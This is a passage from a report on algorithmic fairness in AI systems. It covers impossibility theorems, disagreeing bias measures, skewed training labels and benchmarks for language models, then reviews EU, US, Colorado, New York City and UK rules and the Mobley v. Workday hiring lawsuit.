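| Diabetes in Bangladesh, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban pupils | 27% and 9% | None |
| Ukrainian language exam, girls and boys | 4% and 11% | None |

The last case failed although the base rates were only about six points apart, because the standards are harder to satisfy together when the outcome is rare. The search also used the true outcomes to choose people, so it shows that a nearly fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it without knowing those outcomes. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) offers more practical evidence. Its method adjusts a finished model's outputs to bring selection rates, error rates and reliability as close to equal across groups as possible. In the paper's experiments, this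 improved fairness on these standards taken together, with little loss of performance.

Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score that nearly meets all three conditions must come close to perfect prediction or equal base rates. How close depends on the tolerance, so this result need not contradict Bell and colleagues. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) makes this easy to calculate by showing that the difference in base rates, multiplied by the average distance between a score and the true outcome (0 or 1), cannot exceed a total that grows in proportion to the tolerances.

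If the two groups' calibration errors differ by at most 5 points and each kind of balance holds to within 5 points, the total is at most 0.10. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the average distance can then be as large as 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would meet that limit, so it rules out almost nothing. In the Bangladeshi diabetes data, where the base rates differ by about 45 points, the average distance must be below about 0.10/0.45 = 0.22, which requires a fairly accurate score. The impossibility results therefore matter most where base rates are far apart and predictions are poor.

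A tolerance in percentage points is also unsuitable for rare errors. In a hypothetical face search described by NIST, the false match rate for women was 100 times the rate for men, but the two rates differed by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

### When measures of the same gap disagree

Face recognition researchers have proposed several ways to summarise such gaps in one number. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes measures that use the largest difference between groups, the largest ratio between groups, or the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean. The next table applies all three to the number of false matches per 10,000 comparisons in four groups, for hypothetical systems.

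| System | Rates in the four groups | Highest minus lowest | Highest ÷ lowest | Highest ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 1, 20 | 19 | 20 | 9.5 |
| Y | 1, 20, 20, 20 | 19 | 20 | 2.1 |
| Z | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 4 | 1.8 |

Z looks the least fair by difference and the fairest by either ratio. X and Y score the same on the first two measures, although Y serves three groups badly and X only one, and Y scores better than X on the last measure. But no group has a higher error rate under X than under Y or Z, so a buyer who chose by ratio alone could pick a system that is worse for everyone.

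Fairness measures also conflict in real evaluations. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports on research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which found that no single measure could reliably assess demographic bias. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* describes an evaluation of 19 measures under varied conditions. Different measures led to different conclusions, and the right measure depended on the type of bias.

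Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, had reached a similar conclusion in April, but on much weaker evidence. The study groups people by the first letter of their names, with a range of letters for each group. The accuracy, false positive and false negative results it reports all rank the groups in the same order. Those figures also cannot all be right, because a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3% imply an accuracy of at least 95%, and the study reports 90%.

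ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard published in 2024, recommends applying one threshold to everyone and reporting each group's error rates at that threshold. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows this advice and discourages the older practice of setting a separate threshold for each group. Reporting error rates in the same way makes products easier to compare, but a buyer still has to decide whether a 20-fold difference between very low rates matters more than a fourfold difference between higher ones.

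### When the labels are skewed

The theorems take the base rates as given, but label skew can make the measured rates wrong. Suppose that half of the applicants in both A and B are qualified, but assessors overlook 60% of the qualified people in B. The records will show base rates of 50% and 20%, just as they would if the assessors were right and only 20% of B were qualified. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, like the health measurements that exposed the skew in the healthcare costs algorithm. The COMPAS base rates have the same weakness, because the data records arrests, not offences.

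In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that a fairness requirement can improve accuracy when the training data is skewed, although developers usually expect it to reduce accuracy. They considered two ways in which the data could misrepresent a disadvantaged group. Some of the group's positive examples could be missing at random, or assessors could randomly mislabel some of them as negatives.

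The paper illustrates the case of missing examples with proportions, given here as counts. Groups A and B each have 900 applicants, and the best possible rule accepts 450 from each. In each group, 300 of the accepted applicants would succeed and 150 would fail, while 150 of the rejected applicants would have succeeded. If two thirds of B's successes are removed from the training data, 100 remain among the people the rule accepts and 50 among those it rejects. The data then contain 250 people from B whom the rule would accept. Accepting them produces 150 mistakes, while rejecting them produces only 100. A model that minimises average error therefore rejects everyone in B.

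Equal opportunity, which requires the same acceptance rate for successful people in both groups, prevents this. The best rule still meets the requirement on the skewed data, since it accepts 100 of B's 150 remaining successes and 300 of A's 450, two thirds of each. A rule that rejects all of B meets it only by also rejecting all of A, which would avoid 50 apparent mistakes in B but add 150 in A. Therefore, among the rules that meet the requirement, the one with the fewest errors on the skewed data is also the most accurate on the true population.

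Blum and Stangl showed that equal opportunity also works when the labels are wrong, if the true outcomes are predictable enough and group A is large enough. Equalised odds works for missing examples but less well for wrong labels, because a qualified applicant whom the assessors marked as unqualified counts as a false positive when the best rule accepts them. Even the best rule therefore appears to have a higher false positive rate in group B.

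Training-stage methods are generally weak against label skew, and this exception rests on strong assumptions. The true base rates must be equal, the training data unlimited and the assessors' mistakes random among qualified people. They would not be random if, for example, assessors consistently marked down women who mention a women's rugby team, a pattern that a network can learn. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to other fairness requirements, kinds of skew and populations, but still requires that the most accurate rule already be fair.

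### What share of chief executives should be women?

A request for "a chief executive" has no right answer, so an image generator cannot have a false positive rate for it. Someone has to choose a target for the pictures. The literature survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) finds three kinds of target: equal shares of each group, shares that match real statistics, and equal picture quality for every group. The quality target is compatible with either of the others, since a generator can draw women and men equally well at any ratio.

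The first two targets often conflict. Suppose women are 30% of chief executives in some country and 40% of those in a generator's pictures. The generator shows too many women if the target is the current workforce and too few if the target is equal shares. If only 5% of the pictured executives were women, it would show too few by either target, and people who disagree about the target could still agree that the share should rise. Many generators may be far enough off for such agreement to be possible. The survey cites a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which the pictures came within 5% of US workforce figures for only 8 of 43 occupations.

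Pictures of people in a job that match the actual workforce give an accurate impression of who holds it, which is useful for a news illustration or a lesson about inequality. But someone has to choose the country and year, and matching deliberately reproduces historical skew. Showing each group equally often requires no statistics and avoids giving girls the impression that executives are men, but it can hide a real inequality. Neither approach works for every request, as Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers showed.

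A third approach leaves the choice to the user, who may want a 1950s boardroom or a poster for a girls' school. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system in which the user picks equal shares, the statistics of a region or a custom mix. A language model then rewrites the prompt into versions such as "a doctor with dark skin", and the image generator produces pictures from each in the chosen proportions. Unlike hidden prompt words, this deployment-stage mitigation makes the target visible, but many users will never change the settings and will get the designer's default. The paper's experiments used global statistics where available and equal shares otherwise.

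The share of each group across many outputs also matters little to a user who wants one picture or one sentence. Turkish uses the same pronoun for men and women, so "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". A translator that alternated between the two would use each equally often but would often get the person's gender wrong. Google Translate shows both versions and lets the user choose.

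### When different treatment is correct

Many tests of language models treat any difference between groups as bias. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 bias benchmarks and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group membership. That is a poor standard for some questions. The US military draft applies to men and not women, and a synagogue may limit its search for certain posts to Jewish candidates.

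The team wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. Four benchmarks are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts such as law or employment statistics. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on stated values, such as whether an employer should try harder to recruit from one group.

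Each model gets two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half of the questions that it answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups in the second half. A model that always gives the same answer for both groups scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always picks out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is a difference, scores 1 on difference awareness but 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 on contextual awareness.

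Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o, two of the ten models tested in late 2024, looked almost perfectly fair on two popular earlier benchmarks, with scores of at least 0.95. They rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures, where random guessing would get a third. More capable models were better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but no better at recognising differences.

When the team used four different prompts to tell three of the larger models to be unbiased, their difference awareness scores fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly identified women as over-represented in an occupation then denied it. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups when they should not. A developer who measured only one of these behaviours could conclude that a model had become better at telling when to distinguish between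 groups, when it was only doing so more or less often. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) avoids this by reporting separate results for 1,121 of the questions that require distinguishing between groups and 698 that require equal treatment.

Better information can settle the descriptive questions, although the legal ones apply only to the United States. The normative questions are harder. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) gives two examples about whether to raise the representation of particular groups in an occupation. It classes the one about sewing machine operators as a case for equal treatment and the one about university teachers as a case for recognising differences. An opponent of affirmative action would answer both the same way, even if they accepted every employment statistic behind the benchmark. Wang and colleagues therefore let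 users choose which of the normative benchmarks to apply, and advise against averaging the results into one score.

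## Who decides what counts as unbiased

Mathematics cannot settle whether a hiring tool should select men and women at equal rates, or whether half of the chief executives an image generator depicts should be women. Developers usually choose first, because they have to pick training examples, labels and a measure of success before anyone else sees the system. Lawmakers, standards committees, courts and the organisations that buy the system can then demand something different, while the people it is used to assess usually have the least say.

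### Developers

Developers have a practical claim to decide what counts as unbiased. They hold the training data, they can make a correction at any stage, and one correction reaches every customer. Microsoft, for example, repaired its gender classifier after a critical audit, without needing a new law.

But developers often choose a standard privately, and commercial interests can influence the choice. OpenAI did not tell users how it was diversifying DALL-E 2's pictures. Workday, an American company that sells software for screening job applicants, describes its standard more openly. The company states in a Reuters report, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), that its technology looks only at qualifications and not at "protected traits like race, age, or disability". Ignoring a trait is one standard of fairness, but it does not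 guarantee similar results for each group, because other details in a CV can reveal the trait. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so its choice has a wide effect.

### The European Union's rules for training data

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, limits the developer's freedom to choose what counts as unbiased. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A hospital that buys a diagnostic network is therefore normally a deployer, and the company that made the network is the provider.

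The Act's main rules on training data apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out what the provider must do with the data:

- state the assumptions about what the data measures and represents
- examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination
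- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
- identify gaps in the data and how to address them

The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Requiring representative data addresses representation skew, and the duty to state assumptions could expose label skew. Under such a duty, the makers of the American healthcare algorithm would have had to state that they were using costs to represent medical need, and a reviewer might have questioned it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that the quality requirements also cover labels.

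Historical skew is harder to address, because a dataset can be representative and accurate and still record an unequal world. Article 10 requires the provider to examine such data for bias, but it does not specify what the corrected data should look like or require equal error rates. In the retraining experiments on faces, large gaps remained even with equal numbers from each racial category, so a provider could improve its data considerably and still sell a system that works better for some groups.

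### Standards committees and the delay

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to turn these general duties into technical instructions. Davenport (2025), the convenor of one of their joint committee's working groups, described the Article 10 requirements in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. Providers that follow an officially recognised standard can be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

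Specialists are better placed than a parliament to decide how many test images a medical system needs, and a common method of measurement would let buyers compare products. But if a committee decides how much more often a system may miss disease in women than in men, a small group of experts has made a political decision that few patients had a chance to influence. If the committee standardises only the method, the provider still has to decide what gap is acceptable.

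Lawmakers gave the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring. For systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company with a biased hiring tool therefore has a reason to release it before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterward.

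Legislators have the best democratic claim to set a standard for everyone, since voters can remove them and they debate in public. In this case, however, they wrote a standard with no numbers, then delayed it because the people responsible for the technical details had not finished them.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

Checking whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants from ethnic minorities requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity. European data protection law normally restricts the use of such information. It also gives special protection to data on health, religion and sexual orientation, among other things, but not to data on age or sex.

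The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to the providers of other AI systems and models. One example in the amendment is a tool that scores applications for public permits, where bias could stop some groups from getting a service. The permission also lets providers begin checking for bias before the high-risk duties apply.

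To use this data, the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit access, keep the data secure and record why the data was needed. It cannot pass the data to others, and must delete it after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The European Commission had proposed allowing this use where it was "necessary", but according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), lawmakers restored the tougher test of strict necessity.

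These limits protect people whose ethnicity or health record could be used against them, but they also make bias harder to monitor. A ban on sharing makes it difficult to give the records to an outside auditor. A correction may also stop working when the system is updated or used on different people, as happened when chest X-ray networks moved between hospitals. If the organisation has deleted the records, it might then have to collect them again. Outside the high-risk category, Article 4a permits organisations to look for bias but does not require them to.

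### Disparate impact in the United States

Under the disparate impact doctrine in American discrimination law, an employer can be liable for a practice that excludes one group more than another, even if the employer applies the same rule to everyone and does not intend to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but can still lose if it refused a workable alternative that would have excluded fewer people.

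Under this approach, an applicant does not have to prove that training data caused the unequal result. The employer can fix the problem by changing the data, the model or how it uses the scores, within limits set by other parts of the law.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how the federal government has stopped supporting the disparate-impact doctrine. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. In April President Trump declared a policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability. In December the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

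None of these steps repealed the ban on disparate impact in employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Applicants can still sue. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025), the law firm Fisher Phillips predicted that private lawsuits and state agencies would take over as federal enforcement declined.

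### The order on "woke AI"

A second federal order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed in July 2025. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers, and cites as one example a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings, in pictures.

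In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to get documentation from suppliers. Under the order, a developer can show that it is open about its judgements by disclosing material such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. Such disclosure would have revealed hidden prompt words like those OpenAI reportedly used in DALL-E 2.

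Truthfulness is a clear standard for a picture of a Viking, but people can disagree about what a neutral picture of "a chief executive" would show. Without correction, a model may reproduce the current imbalance in the workforce or exaggerate it. Someone who wants equal representation would call that result biased, while someone who wants the model left alone would call the correction biased. The order in effect treats deliberate corrections with more suspicion than associations a model absorbs from its training text. It applies only to federal purchases, but companies that prefer to maintain one model may apply the same policy to other customers.

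Another order, also from December 2025, targeted state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" as one that might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects. This objection is reasonable where the correct answer differs between groups, but much weaker where the recorded answers are skewed, as when healthcare costs understated Black patients' needs.

### Colorado, New York City and Connecticut

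In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law, which never took effect, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal magistrate judge froze its enforcement, according to LawFuel. Legislators then voted to replace it, 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026.

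Colorado's replacement law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that legislators dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that they also dropped annual impact assessments but kept duties to inform people and keep records. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the records this law requires could help someone who sues under those laws.

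New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Federal agencies have used 0.8 as a rough warning level since 1978, but the city sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although this may expose it to a lawsuit.

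The ratio uses equal selection rates as its standard and does not measure whether the tool rejected qualified people. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. Employers can also face little pressure to comply. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports daily penalties of up to $1,500 per violation and describes the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

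Connecticut took a simpler approach. Mills reports that employers there have been barred since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. The rule keeps the existing standard for discrimination and gives employers a reason to test a tool before relying on it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. The case is a major American test of whether a company that makes hiring software can be liable for discrimination.

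Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that the EEOC supported the idea in April 2024, before the change of administration. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because it did not recruit candidates. She accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, since they had plausibly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

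One objection is that an agent normally acts under someone's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang replies that the legal test is the right to control, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, change its settings, overrule a result or end the contract. On this view, a supplier that scores or recommends applicants can be an agent, but one that only provides a database of applications is not. Chang also argues that the theory can still hold despite the EEOC's change of position, because it is based on the text of Title VII and ordinary agency law.

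In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action over alleged age discrimination, so affected people could be notified and join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reports that the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an advocacy group for older Americans, asked to support the applicants on this point. In March 2026 Lin ruled for the applicants. But two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country had ruled the other way, according to HR Dive (2026), so the same claim could fail there.

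In June, Lin also allowed claims under California law and a disability claim. The plaintiffs allege that the software can screen people out using "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment. If they are right, Workday's policy of not using protected traits would not have prevented the discrimination. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool had a similar weakness, since it could favour men through their choice of verbs.

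The case now depends on whether the applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse nationwide classes for other claims, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. The company argues that:

- employers made the decisions and chose which features to use
- two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data
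- there is no evidence that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not record it, and gave no opinion on causation

Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence. A feature could change who succeeds while those outcomes remain common in both groups of employers. A better test would score the same applications while varying signs of age, as résumé audits vary names.

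Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. A software maker can currently be sued in her court as an employer's agent, but no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. Even if the collective breaks up, individual applicants could continue with their own claims.

Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, which gives them a large advantage over auditors. They also hear from people who say a system harmed them. But the March hearing will come four years after Mobley sued, and the software may have changed several times by then. There are also few lawsuits, partly because many applicants never learn that AI assessed them, according to Claims Journal.

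### Why separate thresholds may be unlawful

Setting a different threshold for each group worked as well as any other correction on tabular data, but the law may prevent American employers from doing it. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If an employer's model tends to give qualified women lower scores than qualified men, the employer might interview men who score at least 70 and women who score at least 65. The lower threshold may correct a fault in the model, but a man who scores 67 is then rejected while a woman with the same score gets an interview.

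Courts would still have to decide whether an AI score counts as an employment test. Even if it does not, treating two people differently because of sex can be intentional discrimination, and a good motive is not usually a defence. A lender that sets a lower threshold for one group faces a similar problem under US credit law. European law can also forbid separate treatment. In 2011 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even though the difference was based on statistics.

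An employer has more freedom to make a test fair before using it than afterward. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the race of those who had passed. The court added that an employer may consider how to design a test fairly before giving it. By analogy, a developer could remove a question that disadvantages women and does not predict job performance, then apply the same threshold to everyone.

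This distinction favours changes to data and training over changes to thresholds. But the boundary is uncertain, because reweighting examples by race or sex also uses those traits, and courts have not settled when that is allowed. Under American law, an employer can therefore risk a disparate-impact claim if it ignores a gap and a claim of intentional discrimination if it corrects the gap by group.

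### The British plan for police face recognition

An organisation that uses a system knows the system's purpose but may not suffer from its mistakes. For example, British police chiefs withdrew a fairer threshold for face searches. The government now plans to reduce the police's freedom to make such decisions alone.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statutory framework with specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies. The Home Office announced the plan on 4 November 2026, after a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. A single independent overseer would take over and expand the work of existing overseers. It would advise on standards and check compliance, and in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police technology would also need independent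 testing for bias by age, gender and race.

The plan does not yet define an acceptable result. The National Physical Laboratory had tested Cognitec's algorithm independently, and the Home Office knew of the gaps, but police kept using it. A testing requirement would change little unless someone had to act on the result. Because the gaps depend so much on the threshold, a useful rule would also cover the threshold police use and require them to report any change to it.

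William Webster, who holds the existing oversight post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but raised similar doubts. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. He had also seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways. The details should appear in a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote.

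The Home Office now expects a new algorithm for retrospective searches to be available to police forces in 2027, and calls it "without bias". That description is too strong if the Home Office means the Idemia algorithm, which had gaps at some thresholds in the laboratory's test.

### Which stage each set of rules favours

| Rules | What they mainly require | Stage they favour |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers examine and improve data | Data |
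| US disparate-impact law | Employers justify unequal results | Any stage, but the limits on group thresholds favour data and training |
| US order on "woke AI" | Suppliers avoid or disclose ideological adjustments | None directly, but it discourages hidden corrections in training and deployment |
| New York City | Employers publish an annual audit | Deployment |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Companies inform people and keep records | Deployment |
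| UK police plan | Police use tested systems under an overseer | Deployment |

The EU places its data duties on the provider, which normally controls the data. The other rules mostly apply to buyers and users, who can refuse a system or change how they use it but seldom retrain it. These rules can still affect earlier stages indirectly. If British police had to reject algorithms with large gaps, suppliers would have a reason to improve their training data, even though no British rule specified how. EU law also sets some requirements for deployment, including that certain deployers assess the effect on fundamental rights.

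### What the public and practitioners prefer

Surveys could show which standard people want, but a large one commissioned by the Home Office did not include that question. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales and found that 64% supported police use of the technology and 11% opposed it. It also found that 97% considered retrospective searches acceptable at least sometimes.

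When respondents could select several concerns from a list, 68% chose misuse or hacking, 49% false identification and only 20% possible bias. These answers don't show that people would accept unequal error rates. The survey took place in January 2025, almost a year before the public learned of the gaps in the police algorithm, and only a quarter of respondents had heard more than a little about police use of face recognition. Someone worried about false identification may also object strongly if they learned that it happens far more often to Black women.

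Support for the technology was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. Black respondents and people aged 16 to 34 were significantly more likely to oppose it. A policy based on the overall majority could therefore give little weight to the people most exposed to false matches.

Ethical Marketing News' *Britons want a say on facial recognition* reports a survey of 2,000 UK adults in which 69% thought the public should have a say in how organisations use facial recognition, and 61% worried that errors could implicate innocent people. Face Int, which sells biometric technology, commissioned the survey, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

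Researchers who asked people what is fair got inconsistent answers. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), found that equal selection rates best matched people's judgements about predicting crime and skin cancer. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena and colleagues asked people to divide loan money between two applicants, and the most popular choice was a split in proportion to their chances of repaying. For *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), Harrison and colleagues asked 502 people about bail decisions. Respondents tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but no preference was universal.

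The three studies offered different choices in different situations, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they make it doubtful that a survey could find one standard for every system. The participants were mostly online volunteers in the United States, and few would have had a personal stake in the decisions.

The best evidence on practitioners' views concerns where to correct bias. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products and surveyed another 267. Many considered collecting better data the most important place to intervene, while researchers had concentrated on changing algorithms. The study was done before chatbots became common, when product teams more often trained their own models. A team that now builds on another company's language model may have no influence over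 the model's pre-training data.

### Whether participation changes a system

The people a system affects can notice harms that its designers miss, and they live with the results. But they may disagree with each other, and a developer can consult them and then ignore what they say. Evidence that participation works therefore has to show that consulting them changed the system.

One such test comes from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They then trained one model on the public's rules and a comparison model on rules written by Anthropic. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on BBQ across nine social categories, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics.

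The participants changed the model during training. But they were chosen to resemble the American population, not because biased answers had harmed them, and Anthropic still decided how to turn their votes into training. A lower BBQ score also doesn't establish that users would get fairer answers in practice.

A smaller project gave more control to people with a direct stake. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues worked with a food charity's donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations. Each participant built a simple model of how they would allocate donations, and the system combined the models' votes to choose where each donation should go. By the study's measures, this improved the distribution of food and people's view of the process. The system was not a deep network, and everyone involved broadly wanted the charity to succeed, whereas police and the people they search for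 have much less in common.

Consultation in Britain has so far changed the government's plans more than the systems themselves. The Home Office held a general consultation and also sought the views of under-represented groups, and the government then promised stronger safeguards. No published evidence shows that these groups influenced the choice of algorithm or threshold.

People have sometimes had more influence by opposing these systems than by participating in decisions about them. Detroit, for example, changed its rules on face searches as part of a settlement with Robert Williams, but only after police had wrongfully arrested him and he had spent years in litigation.
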